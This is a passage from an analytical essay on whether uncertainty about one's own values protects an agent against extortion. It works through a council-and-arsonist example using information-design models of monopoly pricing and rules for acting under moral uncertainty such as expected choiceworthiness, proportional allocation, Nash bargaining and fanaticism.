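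Conrads and Irlenbusch also let some proposers choose whether to find out, at no cost, and about a quarter chose not to. Responders were willing to accept the unequal offer from 58% of these proposers and from 40% of those who had looked, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. In another version, looking succeeded only half the time, so a responder couldn't tell whether an uninformed proposer had avoided the information or tried and failed to get it. Acceptance then rose to 68% for uninformed proposers and stayed at 40% for informed ones.

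These results fit Schelling's remark that genuine ignorance is the most convincing kind, but probably for a different reason. Conrads and Irlenbusch suggest that responders accept a bad offer more readily when they don't think the proposer had bad intentions. An arsonist is unlikely to spare a council just because its ignorance is innocent. Ignorance doesn't always help in the laboratory either. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite an experiment by Roth and Murnighan (1982) in which negotiators offered less to opponents they knew were unaware of how much money there was to share.

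### Ignorance of a threat and ignorance of one's own values

The people in these examples and experiments don't know something about the other side or its offer, or can't act on it. An undecided agent doesn't know its own values, and that kind of ignorance often has different effects.

In the experiments, ignorance helped people who already knew what they wanted. B players who had chosen not to look, and whose partners knew it, asked for exactly 50 points 88% of the time, so A could rely on that request. When proposers could not learn what the responder would get, 30 of 32 chose the option that paid them €6. The parachutist with the broken radio knew which hill he was sitting on and said so. Not hearing from the other side kept these people firm in positions they already had. An undecided agent is more like a parachutist whose radio can receive but who has nothing definite to transmit.

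A kidnapper gets no ransom if nobody receives his message, whatever the family would have been willing to pay. But an agent that is deliberating can usually be reached, and may be easier to reach than most. A council holding an inquiry into the value of its forest invites letters and hears witnesses, so an arsonist can write to it too. By holding the inquiry, the council has also shown, like the sister in *Measure for Measure*, that it might care about what he can destroy. The council could tell its clerk to discard threatening letters and announce this, but a council that knew exactly what the forest was worth could do the same.

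The council also lacks the kind of ignorance that Schelling recommends, because it understands what a fire would do and may well believe the arsonist. Its condition also differs from that of Parfit's father, who still loves his children after taking the drug. The drug destroys the connection between what he values and what he does, whereas a morally uncertain agent keeps that connection. If the council maximises expected choiceworthiness, it will pay up to 106 to save the forest, just as it would if it were certain that the forest was worth 106. An agent whose values have not yet formed is a harder case, since it may not regard losing a forest as bad.

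The protection that comes from being unable to deliver carries over better to an agent with unsettled values, but it depends on the demand. Suppose the arsonist wants the council to promise that it will never protect the forest from logging. A council that is still deciding what the forest is worth can't make that promise convincingly, because it may be persuaded of theory B next year. The arsonist may see this and not make the threat. But if he wants money, the council can hand over 20 without deciding what the forest is worth.

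Indecision can also prevent payment if the council's members can't agree on what to do. If the arsonist's gains and costs are in the same proportion as Alice's, he should leave the council alone when he expects it to miss his deadline more than two-thirds of the time, even if it would pay whenever it did decide. But indecision helps only when he needs the council to act. Suppose he threatens to burn the forest if the council hires a warden. A deadlocked council won't hire one, which is what he wants.

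The inability must also be outside the target's control, as it is with a compulsory secret ballot. A council can call an emergency meeting, and is likely to do so if someone threatens its forest, so the arsonist's deadline may bring about the decision he needs. A time lock protects a bank better than a slow guard does, because threats cannot make the lock open early.

A restricted agenda can protect an undecided agent for a while. Suppose the council sends officials to negotiate with a neighbouring authority about roads. If the council has no agreed position on the forest, its officials have no instructions about it, and the neighbour will find it hard to use a threat against the forest in the talks. But the council is trying to reach a position, and once it does, its officials may be free to discuss the forest. The council could keep the forest off the agenda for longer by adopting a rule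 against discussing it, but it could adopt that rule even if it had already decided its position.

Indecision can protect the council only if the arsonist notices it and believes it is real. A visitor can see that a house is empty or that a man is raving, but buyers also say "we haven't made up our minds" when they are holding out for a lower price. If the arsonist takes it for a tactic, he may commit himself anyway, and the council will be no better off than Bob on his holiday. A council that publishes its minutes can more easily prove it is divided than a single person can. But if the minutes record how each member voted, the arsonist can also see whose vote he needs to change.

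## Does learning your own values raise or lower what can be extorted from you?

A council that finishes studying its forest should know better what it would lose in a fire. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit I. J. Good with proving in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected utility of an agent acting alone. But they note that this guarantee does not hold in games, because other people can respond to what the agent knows. An arsonist who hears about the study may change his demand before the council has decided anything.

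### From a price to a ransom

A model of monopoly pricing helps to show what the arsonist might do. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) consider a buyer who isn't sure how much she would value a product. She gets some information about its value to her, and then a monopolist names a take-it-or-leave-it price. He knows how likely each valuation is and what kind of information she gets, but not what she learned. Their motivating example is an app that collects customer reviews. The app helps a single shopper choose better, but shops may raise their prices if every shopper has it.

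Roesler and Szentes write only about trade. To apply their model to extortion, let the price be the ransom and the valuation be the loss the target would suffer if the threatener carried out the threat. A buyer with valuation *v* gains *v* − *p* by buying at price *p*, and a target who would lose *v* saves the same amount by paying a ransom of *p*, so the two make the same decisions. But a buyer who refuses to pay loses nothing, whereas a target who refuses loses *v*. The target's expected loss is therefore the average value of *v* minus the buyer's expected gain.

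Suppose *v* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the target knows only this, and the threatener knows that she knows only this, he demands 0.5 and she pays. Liu, Bernhardt and Câmara (2023), in *Extracting surplus by walking away from acquiring information*, describe a buyer in this position as at the monopolist's mercy, since he can charge her entire expected valuation. The uninformed target is likewise ideal for a threatener, because nobody would pay him more than 0.5 on average.

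Now suppose she knows her exact loss and he doesn't. She pays a ransom of *p* only if her loss is at least *p*, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, so he expects to make *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 0.5, so he demands the same ransom as before, but she refuses half the time and his expected profit falls to 0.25. When she pays, she gives up 0.5 to avoid a loss that averages 0.75, a gain of 0.25. Including the times she refuses, her average gain is 0.125.

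### Why knowing less can be better

The target can do better still if she has only partial knowledge of her loss. Suppose she learns only whether it would be above or below 0.62. If it is above, which happens 38% of the time, she expects to lose 0.81. If it is below, she expects to lose 0.31. The threatener can demand 0.81 and get it 38% of the time, making about 0.308 on average, or he can demand 0.31 and always get it. He does slightly better with the lower demand. The target will sometimes pay 0.31 to prevent a smaller loss, but on average she loses less than she would if she knew her exact loss.

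Roesler and Szentes find the best partial knowledge a buyer could have. It gives her an estimate of her valuation, and the chance that this estimate is at least *x* is about 0.204/*x*, for any *x* from 0.204 to 0.87. For a target with such an estimate of her loss, a ransom of 0.4 would succeed about 51% of the time and a ransom of 0.8 about 25% of the time, and either would bring in about 0.204 on average. The threatener therefore gains nothing by demanding more than 0.204, which the target always pays. The target can't lower the ransom further by making high estimates rarer, because her estimates must average 0.5 and can't be more spread out than the true losses.

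The table adds the case of a target who learns in secret at a tiny cost, which comes from a later model.

| What the target knows | Ransom | Chance she pays | Threatener's profit | Target's gain | Target's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as the threatener knows | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Her exact loss | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Whether her loss is above 0.62 | 0.31 | 100% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
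| The best partial knowledge | 0.20 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| What she chooses to learn in secret, at a tiny cost | 0.715 | 28.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

With the best partial knowledge, the target pays the demand whatever her estimate is. The estimate helps her only because the threatener fears that she would refuse a higher demand if her estimate were low. It therefore helps only if he knows what kind of question she has investigated but not the answer. If he knew her exact loss, he would demand that amount, and she would lose 0.5 on average, as she would if she knew nothing.

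A council could try to arrange this by commissioning an inquiry, publishing its terms of reference and keeping its findings confidential. Publishing the council's minutes would prove to an arsonist that it was divided, but would be a mistake here if the minutes also recorded what it had concluded.

The best case, however, depends on which ransom the threatener picks when several suit him equally well. He is equally happy with any ransom from 0.20 to 0.87, and Roesler and Szentes assume that he picks the lowest. If he picked the highest, the target's gain would vanish. She can guard against this by accepting a slightly smaller gain, as with the cut-off at 0.62, where he strictly prefers the low demand. Roesler and Szentes also show that different kinds of partial knowledge can leave the buyer with any gain from nothing to 0.30. So once a threat is certain to come, some self-knowledge is never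 worse for the target than being known to have none, but it may be no better.

Much also depends on how her possible losses are spread. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the valuation is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A target who knew which it was would face a ransom of 1 and pay it half the time, so her expected loss would be 0.5 and complete self-knowledge would gain her nothing. This is roughly the position of someone torn between a theory on which the threatened thing matters enormously and one on which it doesn't matter at all. Partial knowledge would still help a great deal, because an inquiry that left her with a suitable range of credences could bring the ransom down to 0.187.

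Liu and colleagues find that she could lower it further, to 0.159, by committing not to look at the results if the demand is above her average valuation. She would then refuse a demand for 0.6 without looking, because she stands to lose only 0.5 on average, so the threatener can't profit from the possibility that her estimate is high. A cost of looking can make this commitment credible, because the information is unlikely to be worth its cost when the demand is very high. But the same cost hurts her at low demands if she waits to hear the demand before deciding whether to look. If he asks for slightly more than 0.159, she won't think it worth looking and will pay. Liu and colleagues find that when the buyer's valuation is always at least the seller's cost, a buyer who can't commit to looking is typically worse off for this reason.

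### Learning in secret

An agent usually examines its values in private. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) changes the model so that the seller can't see what the buyer chooses to learn, and learning takes the buyer a little effort. If the threatener were certain to demand 0.20, the target would pay no matter what she learned, so she would learn nothing. He could then demand 0.5. She will investigate her own loss only if she expects a demand she might want to refuse.

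As the cost of learning shrinks towards zero, the ransom settles at about 0.715. The target's estimates follow the same pattern as with the best partial knowledge, so the threatener is still indifferent between all ransoms from 0.20 to 0.87. But 0.715 is the only one of these at which she learns exactly what she needs. She knows for certain whether her loss would be above or below the ransom, and learning more would not change her decision. She pays 28.5% of the time. On average she hands over about 0.20, the same as with the best partial knowledge, but she also loses about 0.26 because the threatener carries out the threats she refuses.

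Ravid and colleagues conclude that already having information can be much better than being able to get it easily. They suggest that this is why experienced traders may get better prices than novices, even when novices could easily find out what an asset is worth. Likewise, a target of a threat who has already worked out what she values, and is known to have done so, expects to lose 0.375, while one who could work it out in private with almost no effort expects to lose 0.46.

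Making reflection easier can even hurt the target. Ravid and colleagues also solve an example in which learning is much more costly, and the demand varies at random between about 0.23 and 0.73. The target's gain, net of the cost of learning, is about 0.07, compared with 0.04 when learning costs next to nothing. If learning is completely free, several outcomes are possible, and in the one that is best for both sides, she learns her exact loss and he demands 0.5.

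### When self-knowledge deters a threat

These figures assume that the threatener always makes his threat. Suppose instead that he can choose not to, and that preparing and delivering it costs him 0.22. The threat is still worth making against a target who knows nothing, one who knows her exact loss, or one who knows only whether her loss is above 0.62. It isn't worth making against a target with the best partial knowledge or one who learns cheaply in secret, because he would make only 0.20, so these targets lose nothing. If he always made the threat, the secret learner would be almost as badly off as someone who knows nothing.

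For a secret learner, though, this depends on the timing. If she can see the threatener preparing and has time to think before he makes his demand, he shouldn't start. If she has to think before she knows whether anyone will threaten her, she can't be sure of deterring him. If she were certain that no threat would come, she wouldn't make the effort to learn, and he would then have a target who would pay 0.5. In equilibrium he threatens her just often enough to make learning worth the effort. The less effort learning takes, the less often he threatens her.

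A buyer who wants the lowest price and a target who wants to deter threats should seek the same knowledge. Roesler and Szentes prove that the partial knowledge that is best for the buyer also gives the seller the lowest profit possible under any information. In the uniform case, that profit is about 0.204. If threatening costs less than that, nothing the target could learn about herself will prevent the threat. If it costs more than 0.5, she won't be threatened. In between, whether she faces a threat depends on what she knows and what the threatener thinks she knows.

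The model also leaves out the cost of carrying out a threat after the target refuses. Suppose this costs the threatener 0.1. A target who knows nothing about her loss always pays, so the threatener never bears this cost and still makes 0.5. A target who knows her exact loss will sometimes refuse, so he lowers his demand to 0.45 to make refusal less likely, and his profit falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. A cost of 0.22 for making the threat would now deter him from threatening her. Self-knowledge is more useful to the target when punishment costs the threatener more, because she will sometimes refuse.

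The cost of collecting a ransom has the opposite effect. Suppose the threatener has to spend 0.6 on every payment he collects, perhaps on couriers and laundering. A target who knows nothing will pay at most 0.5, so threatening her can't be profitable. But if he knows that she knows her exact loss, he can demand 0.8. She pays a fifth of the time, and he makes 0.2 each time she does. Her expected loss is then 0.48, compared with zero if she had stayed ignorant. Ravid and colleagues reach a similar result for sellers. If supplying the product costs the seller at least the buyer's average valuation, and learning is at all costly for the buyer, the buyer learns nothing and there is no trade. An expensive form of extortion therefore works only on people who might care a great deal about something and can know whether they do.

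### Doubtful threats, repeated demands and unknown values

The model assumes that the threatener always carries out a threat if the target refuses. If the target thinks he will do so only half the time, her expected loss from refusing halves, and so does every ransom and profit in the table. The order of the cases stays the same.

It also assumes that he makes only one demand. Real extortionists often come back with a lower one, since carrying out the threat brings them nothing. Libgober and Mu (2023), in *Coasian Dynamics under Informational Robustness*, study a seller who can make repeated offers and can't commit to future prices. If the buyer knows her own valuation, she expects the price to fall and waits. When both sides are patient, economists expect the seller's first price to be close to the lowest valuation she might have, provided this is above his costs. A target who knows her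 own values should therefore do much better than she does in the table if the threatener can't resist trying again.

This advantage is less secure for a target who is still learning. Libgober and Mu describe equilibria in which the seller never lowers his price, because the buyer would respond to any surprising change by finding out more about the product, and he is better off if she doesn't. An extortionist might likewise stick to a high demand for fear that a new one would prompt the target to reconsider how much she really cares.

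The model also assumes that the threatener knows how likely each possible loss is and how the target learns about it. Libgober and Mu relax the assumption about learning. Their seller doesn't know how the buyer learns, so at every stage he plans for the kind of learning that would hurt his future profits most. For any price, the worst case is that she learns only whether her valuation is above a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that if her valuation isn't above it, her expected valuation equals the price and she has no reason to buy.

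In the uniform case, the threshold for a ransom of *p* is 2*p*, so the target pays with a probability of only 1 − 2*p*. The threatener does best to demand 0.25, which guarantees him a profit of 0.125. He would demand twice as much from a target he knew to be fully informed, and a cost of only 0.13 for making the threat would deter him. An agent may therefore gain some protection if outsiders can't tell how it makes up its mind, but only against a cautious threatener. A bolder one might guess that the agent knows nothing and demand 0.5.

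All these results fit moral uncertainty better than the other ways of having unsettled values. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness can treat its credence-weighted valuation as an estimate that further moral inquiry may raise or lower. An agent with no fixed rate of exchange between the things it cares about may have no exact loss to discover. If an agent's values haven't formed yet, the threatener has no known range of losses from which to calculate a ransom.

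### The arborist and the baker

The ransom model allows only two responses, paying or refusing. But people who think harder about what they want often discover new options, and London and Mohseni argue that this can remove much of the conflict from a dispute. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild, and each claims it. They can cooperate and divide the fruit, or each can try to get all of it and risk getting none. At first each sees any gain for one as an equal loss for the other, and thinks dividing the orange is no better than fighting over it.

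On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker realises that he wants the rind, for his pastries. There are now two ways to divide the orange. Giving the fruit to the arborist and the rind to the baker is better for both than fighting, and the reverse is worse for both. The conflict had looked zero-sum, with one side's gains exactly matching the other's losses, but now both can win.

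London and Mohseni call this refining one's values, although it also means describing one's options more precisely. If an option seems worth 5 but turns out to have one version worth 8 and another worth 2, the agent can choose the better version. They prove that an agent should expect to gain by refining its best option if it is unsure how the versions will compare and its current valuation equals the average of the valuations it expects to have after reflection. If thinking takes time or effort, the agent should continue until the next refinement is no longer worth it.

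London and Mohseni also consider an agent with two values and no way to weigh one against the other. Refinement may reveal an option that is best on both counts, so the agent can choose it without deciding how much each value matters. They claim only that this has some chance of happening when such an option is among the possibilities.

These results do apply to threats if the threatener's demand is already fixed, since the target is then in effect making a decision alone. A council that cares about both trees and public money might divide "refuse to pay" into two options: refuse and do nothing, or refuse and cut a firebreak. The firebreak might save most of the trees for less than the ransom. But an arsonist might also divide "burn the forest" into burning it on a wet day or in a drought, and he has the same reason to expect that refinement will help him.

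### Does refinement help against threats?

London and Mohseni have separate theorems for conflicts in which each side responds to the other. One concerns a zero-sum game in which each player has two actions and chooses between them at random in equilibrium. One player then refines an action into two versions, which slightly changes both players' payoffs. London and Mohseni conclude that both players can expect to gain if the changes to each player's payoffs are independent and average out to zero. They say this fails if the game remains zero-sum, as it would in chess or poker, but they think that is rare in markets and diplomacy.

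The result is weaker for the player who didn't refine anything. The proof shows that this player's expected gain is zero to a first approximation if the players stay close to their original equilibrium. To show that both gain, London and Mohseni assume that the players reach whichever equilibrium has the highest combined payoff. That might be reasonable for an arborist and a baker who want to get along. But a threatener who can commit first will choose the outcome best for him, and may not care about the combined payoff.

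Extortion also lacks the structure this theorem assumes. The arsonist gains nothing from a fire, so both sides already want to avoid one. The arsonist's power comes from that shared interest, because it gives the council a reason to pay. Finding more outcomes that both sides prefer to a fire wouldn't remove that power.

The other theorem is about the Nash bargaining solution, which measures each side's gains against what it would get if talks failed. Suppose the parties have been dividing a resource as a single thing, then discover that it has two parts they can allocate separately. If there is some chance that they weigh the parts differently, both can expect to do better. The further apart their priorities are, the more there is to gain. If the arborist puts 90% of the orange's value in the seeds and the baker puts 90% in the rind, cutting the orange in half gives each half of what the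 whole is worth to them, while giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind gives each 90%.

But the theorem assumes that what each side would get if talks failed is fixed, and a threat works by changing that. London and Mohseni don't model such changes, and they leave for later work the question of how agents might signal that they intend to learn their values. Trading the parts also requires some openness about what each side has learned. The baker can't get the rind in exchange for the seeds without revealing that he wants the rind. In the ransom model, by contrast, the target benefits from self-knowledge only if she keeps what she learns to herself.

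Suppose the whole orange is worth 1 to each of them and they can pay each other money. Before they reflect, they agree to split it and get 0.5 each. Reflection raises the total from 1 to 1.8, or 0.9 each. But while explaining why he wants the rind, the baker mentions a jar of candied peel that is worth 1 to him, and the arborist commits herself to smashing it if they fail to agree. Carrying out the threat wouldn't hurt her, but it would lower what he gets without an agreement from 0 to −1. The Nash solution now gives her 1.4 and him 0.4, so he is worse off than if they had cut the orange in half. If the jar were worth less than 0.8 to him, he would still gain from reflecting.

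## Can a threat work against values its target has not yet adopted?

The arborist could hold the baker's candied peel to ransom only because the baker already valued it. In *The importance of what we care about*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1982) treats this vulnerability as part of caring. A person who cares about something is invested in it, so he loses when it is harmed and benefits when it does well. If so, a council that doesn't yet care about its forest loses nothing when an arsonist burns the trees.

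Military planners start from much the same idea. U.S. Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006) tells commanders to profile an adversary's "value structures" and list the assets its leaders value most, so that American forces can threaten those assets. A National Institute for Public Policy paper (NIPP 2025) adds that people assign value subjectively, so a threat that deters one opponent may not deter another who looks similar. Wright (2025) describes Strategic Command's assessments as snapshots of how an adversary will see the costs and benefits of action and restraint at a particular time.

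These planners want to prevent attacks, but an extortionist needs the same list of what the target values. If the target hasn't decided what it values, that list would seem to be empty, or at least soon out of date.

### Wanting, caring and being unsure

A person can have a feeling about the forest without yet valuing it. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, argues that a desire does not by itself give a person a reason to satisfy it, though some philosophers hold that any desire gives at least a weak one. He imagines a father who finds in himself a sudden desire to kill the son he loves. Because the father wants no part of the desire, he has no reason to shoot, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. According to Frankfurt, a person who has a desire faces the problem of whether to accept it as his own and rank it among his priorities, or shut it out.

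Suppose an arsonist threatens to burn a town's old oaks unless a new councillor votes his way. She feels an unexpected fondness for the oaks but has not decided whether to accept that feeling. Until she decides, on Frankfurt's account, the threat gives her no reason to give in. She may give in anyway, because Frankfurt allows that a desire someone has disowned can still overpower them, and the arsonist needs only her vote. Frankfurt also thinks that people usually accept their own feelings without effort or even noticing, so she may already value the oaks while believing that she is undecided. An agent can also react to danger without having accepted any values. An insect dodges a swatter without deliberating, and small children, in Frankfurt's view, do whatever their strongest impulse moves them to do.

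A morally uncertain council is vulnerable for a different reason. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd borrows from MacAskill and colleagues the idea of a morally conscientious agent, who cares about doing right and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. Such an agent has already adopted the value of doing right, so a threat can work through any moral theory the agent thinks might be true. The council can worry that letting the forest burn would be a serious wrong without believing theory B.

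### What the council would pay

A council that maximises expected choiceworthiness will, as before, pay up to 106 to save the forest, almost all of it because of a theory the council thinks is probably false. A council that follows only its favourite theory, theory A, will pay at most 10.

The figure of 106 depends on the assumption that a unit of public money matters equally under all three theories. If money mattered half as much under theory B as under the others, theory B would carry less weight and the limit would be

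(0.6 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000) ÷ (0.6 + 0.05 + 0.3),

or about 59. If money mattered ten times as much under theory B, the limit would be about 529. The arsonist therefore gains if he can talk the council into a scale that favours theory B.

The council might try to finish its inquiry before the arsonist arrives. Suppose that he can see its conclusion and loses nothing by making a threat, and that the council can afford any sum. If the council is still undecided, he demands 106. If it has decided, he has a 60% chance of being able to get 10, a 10% chance of 1,000 and a 30% chance of nothing, which also averages 106. Deciding first makes the ransom less predictable but doesn't change the average.

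Now suppose that the council has a budget of only 50. While undecided, it hands over all 50, because it expects to lose 106 if it refuses. If it has decided on theory B, it also pays 50, but under theory A it pays 10 and under theory C nothing. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 50, or 11. (If it kept its conclusion private, the arsonist would do best to demand 10, which he would get 70% of the time.)

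The effect reverses when the threat is expensive to prepare. Suppose the budget is ample, but the arsonist must spend 150 to prepare the threat. He leaves the undecided council alone because it would pay only 106. If the council decides first, he leaves it alone under theories A and C, but under theory B he can demand 1,000. Deciding first therefore costs the council 100 on average.

| Council's budget | Cost of threatening | Undecided council pays | Council that decides first pays on average |
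|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 0 | 106 | 106 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 11 |
| Ample | 50 | 106 | 100 |
| Ample | 150 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 150 | 0 | 20 |

A cap on payment makes indecision costly because it limits what the arsonist can get from a council that is sure of theory B, but may do little to limit what he can get from an undecided one. The undecided council counts the full 1,000 in its expected loss, even though it could never pay that much. If *b* is the budget and *v* is the forest's value under each theory, the undecided council pays the smaller of *b* and the average of *v*. A council that decides first pays the smaller of *b* and *v* under the theory it adopts. On average, this can't be more than the undecided council pays, and it is usually less.

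If threatening has a cost, the arsonist will ignore anyone who would pay less than that cost. This can protect an undecided council, because averaging the theories can bring its payment below the cost, even if one of the theories alone would put it far above. But a cost of 50, as in the third row, doesn't help the undecided council at all, and slightly favours deciding first. Indecision protects the council only if the cost is above 106, the most it would pay while undecided, but below what it could pay if it were sure of theory B. This is impossible with a budget of 106 or less, because the undecided council would already hand over its whole budget.

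Indecision is probably a disadvantage for a small council that receives a threatening letter, since letters are cheap to send and council budgets are tight. A rich target that would be expensive to threaten has more reason to stay undecided. Deciding first would also expose it to a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000, which might worry it more than the average loss of 100 suggests.

### Other rules for acting under uncertainty

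These results assume that the council maximises expected choiceworthiness. Philosophers have proposed several other rules, and the arsonist's chance of success varies greatly between them.

Following the favourite theory protects the council's money, but the result depends on how the council counts theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, list this dependence among the rule's main defects. Suppose the council notices that theory A has three versions that disagree about an unrelated question, and gives each a credence of 0.2. Theory C, at 0.3, is now its favourite, so the council pays nothing, although its views about trees haven't changed.

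Lloyd describes a variant that avoids this problem, under which an agent chooses the option that is most likely to be best. If the arsonist demands 9, paying is best under theories A and B, which together have a credence of 0.7, so the council pays. If he demands 11, paying is best only under theory B, so the council refuses. Dividing theory A into versions makes no difference. But like the favourite-theory rule, the variant ignores how much is at stake, so the council would refuse to pay 11 to remove a 10% chance of losing something worth 1,000.

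In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. If she has 60% credence in the first, and each theory implies that its own cause is five times better than the other, she maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to deworming. Their intuition is that she should instead split her money according to her credences, and they note that some large philanthropists appear to do this already.

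Under such a proportional rule, a council with a budget of 50 would assign 30 to theory A, 5 to theory B and 15 to theory C. Under theory A the forest is worth only 10, so the council would spend at most 10 of that 30 on the ransom. It would spend all 5 of theory B's share and none of theory C's. It would therefore pay at most 15, compared with 50 if it maximised expected choiceworthiness.

The rule must be applied with care, because paying part of a ransom achieves nothing. If the arsonist demands 20, a council that follows the rule literally might pay 15 and lose the forest as well. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar mistake, in which someone splits a pile of bricks between two flooding mineshafts and the animals in both die. They suggest imagining that each theory has a representative who owns its share of the money and can make deals with the others. The representatives would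 pay only if their combined contributions met the demand.

These imaginary owners might each hope that another would pay. If the arsonist demands 5, either theory A's representative or theory B's could pay alone, but each would rather keep the money. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a target might deter threats by splitting itself into subagents, partly because of this temptation to free-ride, though it presents the strategy as uncertain to work. If the representatives can make binding deals, as Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose, they should be able to share the cost, which would remove this protection.

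Deals could also raise the limit above 15. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* describes bargains that extend over time. Someone with 40% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong might order a salad now and, in return, give more weight to the other theory later. Similarly, theory B's representative could borrow the 35 that the others have left over and repay it from future budgets, so the arsonist would get all 50. If the council receives 50 every year, theory B's share is 5 a year, and the loan would take seven years to repay. To keep the limit at 15, the council would have to forbid such borrowing.

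The proportional rule can make a rich council easier to extort. With a budget of 10,000, theory B's share is 1,000, and its representative would spend all of it on the forest. Theory A's representative would contribute at most 10 more. The council would pay up to 1,010, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness would limit it to 106. The two rules give the same limit at a budget of 960, and the proportional rule makes the council harder to extort only when its budget is smaller than that.

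Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a more formal kind of bargaining between theories, using a version of the Nash solution that gives theories with higher credence more influence. The outcome depends heavily on what the council assumes would happen if the theories failed to agree. If failure means doing nothing and letting the forest burn, the council never pays, because paying is worse than doing nothing under theory C, and no agreement can be worse than disagreement under any theory.

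If failure means the worst available outcome under each theory, the council should choose at random. Suppose the arsonist demands 50 and *x* is the chance that the council pays. Theory B gains in proportion to *x*, and theories A and C gain in proportion to 1 − *x*. With credences of 0.1 and 0.9, the solution maximises

*x*^0.1 × (1 − *x*)^0.9,

which gives *x* = 0.1. The arsonist faces the same odds as he would against a council that had made up its mind in private. He does best to demand 10, which theory B and theory A both favour paying, and he gets it 70% of the time. With an ample budget he would do better to demand 1,000 and get it a tenth of the time.

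Philosophers usually judge these rules by whether they recommend sensible actions, not by whether they deter arsonists. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, while *Wheeling and dealing* tentatively favours internal bargaining. A council could maximise expected choiceworthiness in its ordinary decisions and still refuse to pay ransoms under a by-law.

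### When an unlikely theory sets the price

Another danger of maximising expected choiceworthiness is that a theory can dominate the council's decision with far less than 10% credence. Suppose the council moves a thousandth of its credence from theory C to theory D, under which the forest is worth 1,000,000. Its limit rises from 106 to 1,106, although it is 99.9% sure that theory D is false. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for cases like this, where a theory with very low credence determines the choice because the stakes are enormous if it is true.

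The best-known illustration, Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), involves uncertainty about facts. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises Pascal a large reward for handing over his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest makes the exchange seem worthwhile. A threat of sufficiently terrible harm would work the same way.

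Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example closer to the council's. Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't feel anything, but because about 10^19 of them are alive at any time, she devotes nearly all her time, money and energy to reducing their suffering. Someone who reasons like Heiyau would be easy to extort. If she has a one-in-a-million credence that an insect matters as much as a chicken, a threat to poison a billion insects should weigh as much with her as a threat to poison a thousand chickens. Poisoning insects is also cheap, and few people would try to stop it.

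Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is about to give money to save a child from malaria when he sees evidence that another charity reliably converts people to a certain religion. He has almost no faith in the religion, but if it were true, saving a soul would be astronomically more valuable than saving a life. They say such a small credence can "take hostage" the donor's decisions. Nobody is threatening him, but a threatener could deliberately use the same weakness by choosing the theory with the highest stakes among those the target can't quite rule out.

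The target could try to block this by limiting how much any outcome can matter, or by giving some outlandish theories zero credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite defenders of both responses for factual uncertainty. They also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any way of avoiding fanaticism leads to timidity, which means refusing even a tiny reduction in the chance of success, however much larger the prize becomes. A timid council would be harder to mug, but it might also pass up excellent opportunities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't take a side on whether fanaticism is a mistake.

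Bargaining between theories offers more protection. Kaczmarek and colleagues show that multiplying all of one theory's values by ten leaves the Nash solution unchanged. Under the proportional rule, a council with a budget of 50 would assign 0.05 to theory D, whether the forest's value under that theory was a million or a trillion. The arsonist therefore gains nothing by exaggerating the stakes under theory D. He has to make the council more confident that theory D is true, which is probably harder.

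The protection is incomplete, because Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the Nash approach can still favour a theory with 1% credence if the theory with 99% would lose much more from disagreement. Suppose the popular theory prefers option A to option B by 1 unit, and B to disagreement by 200. If the unpopular theory prefers B and ranks A barely above disagreement, the Nash approach selects B. A council that uses this approach therefore has to be careful about which outcome it treats as disagreement.

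### More to threaten, at a discount

An undecided agent also gives threateners more targets. A council that has settled on theory C doesn't care about the forest, and perhaps cares only about its residents' incomes. If the council is undecided, a threatener can target incomes, the forest or anything else that might turn out to matter. But the council gives each of these less weight the more it doubts the theory under which it matters.

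The two effects can offset each other. Suppose an agent divides its credence equally among ten theories, each of which values a different thing at 100 and the other nine at nothing. While undecided, the agent would pay up to 10 to protect any one of these things and 100 to protect them all. After deciding, it would pay up to 100 for one and nothing for the rest. If each threat costs the threatener 5, the undecided agent may face ten threats and the decided agent only one, but both pay 100 in total. If each threat costs 20, the undecided agent faces none, because each would bring in at most 10, while the decided agent still pays 100.

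A threatener can avoid the discount by threatening several things at once. If one bomb could destroy all ten and cost 20 to build, he could demand 100 from the undecided agent too. A forest fire is a little like this, because it would destroy the walkers' path, the timber and the beetles as well as the ancient trees. The discount protects the agent more when the things it might come to value are in different places and would have to be attacked in different ways.

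The discount also applies to what the threatener demands. Suppose the arsonist wants the council to plough up an old meadow, which would be worth 2,000 under theory B and nothing under the other two. The council's weighted value for the meadow is 200, so it should refuse to give up the meadow to save a forest worth 106. It would also refuse if it were certain of theory B, but it would comply if it were certain of theory A. A threatener who wants to exploit an unlikely theory should therefore ask for something that matters little under that theory.

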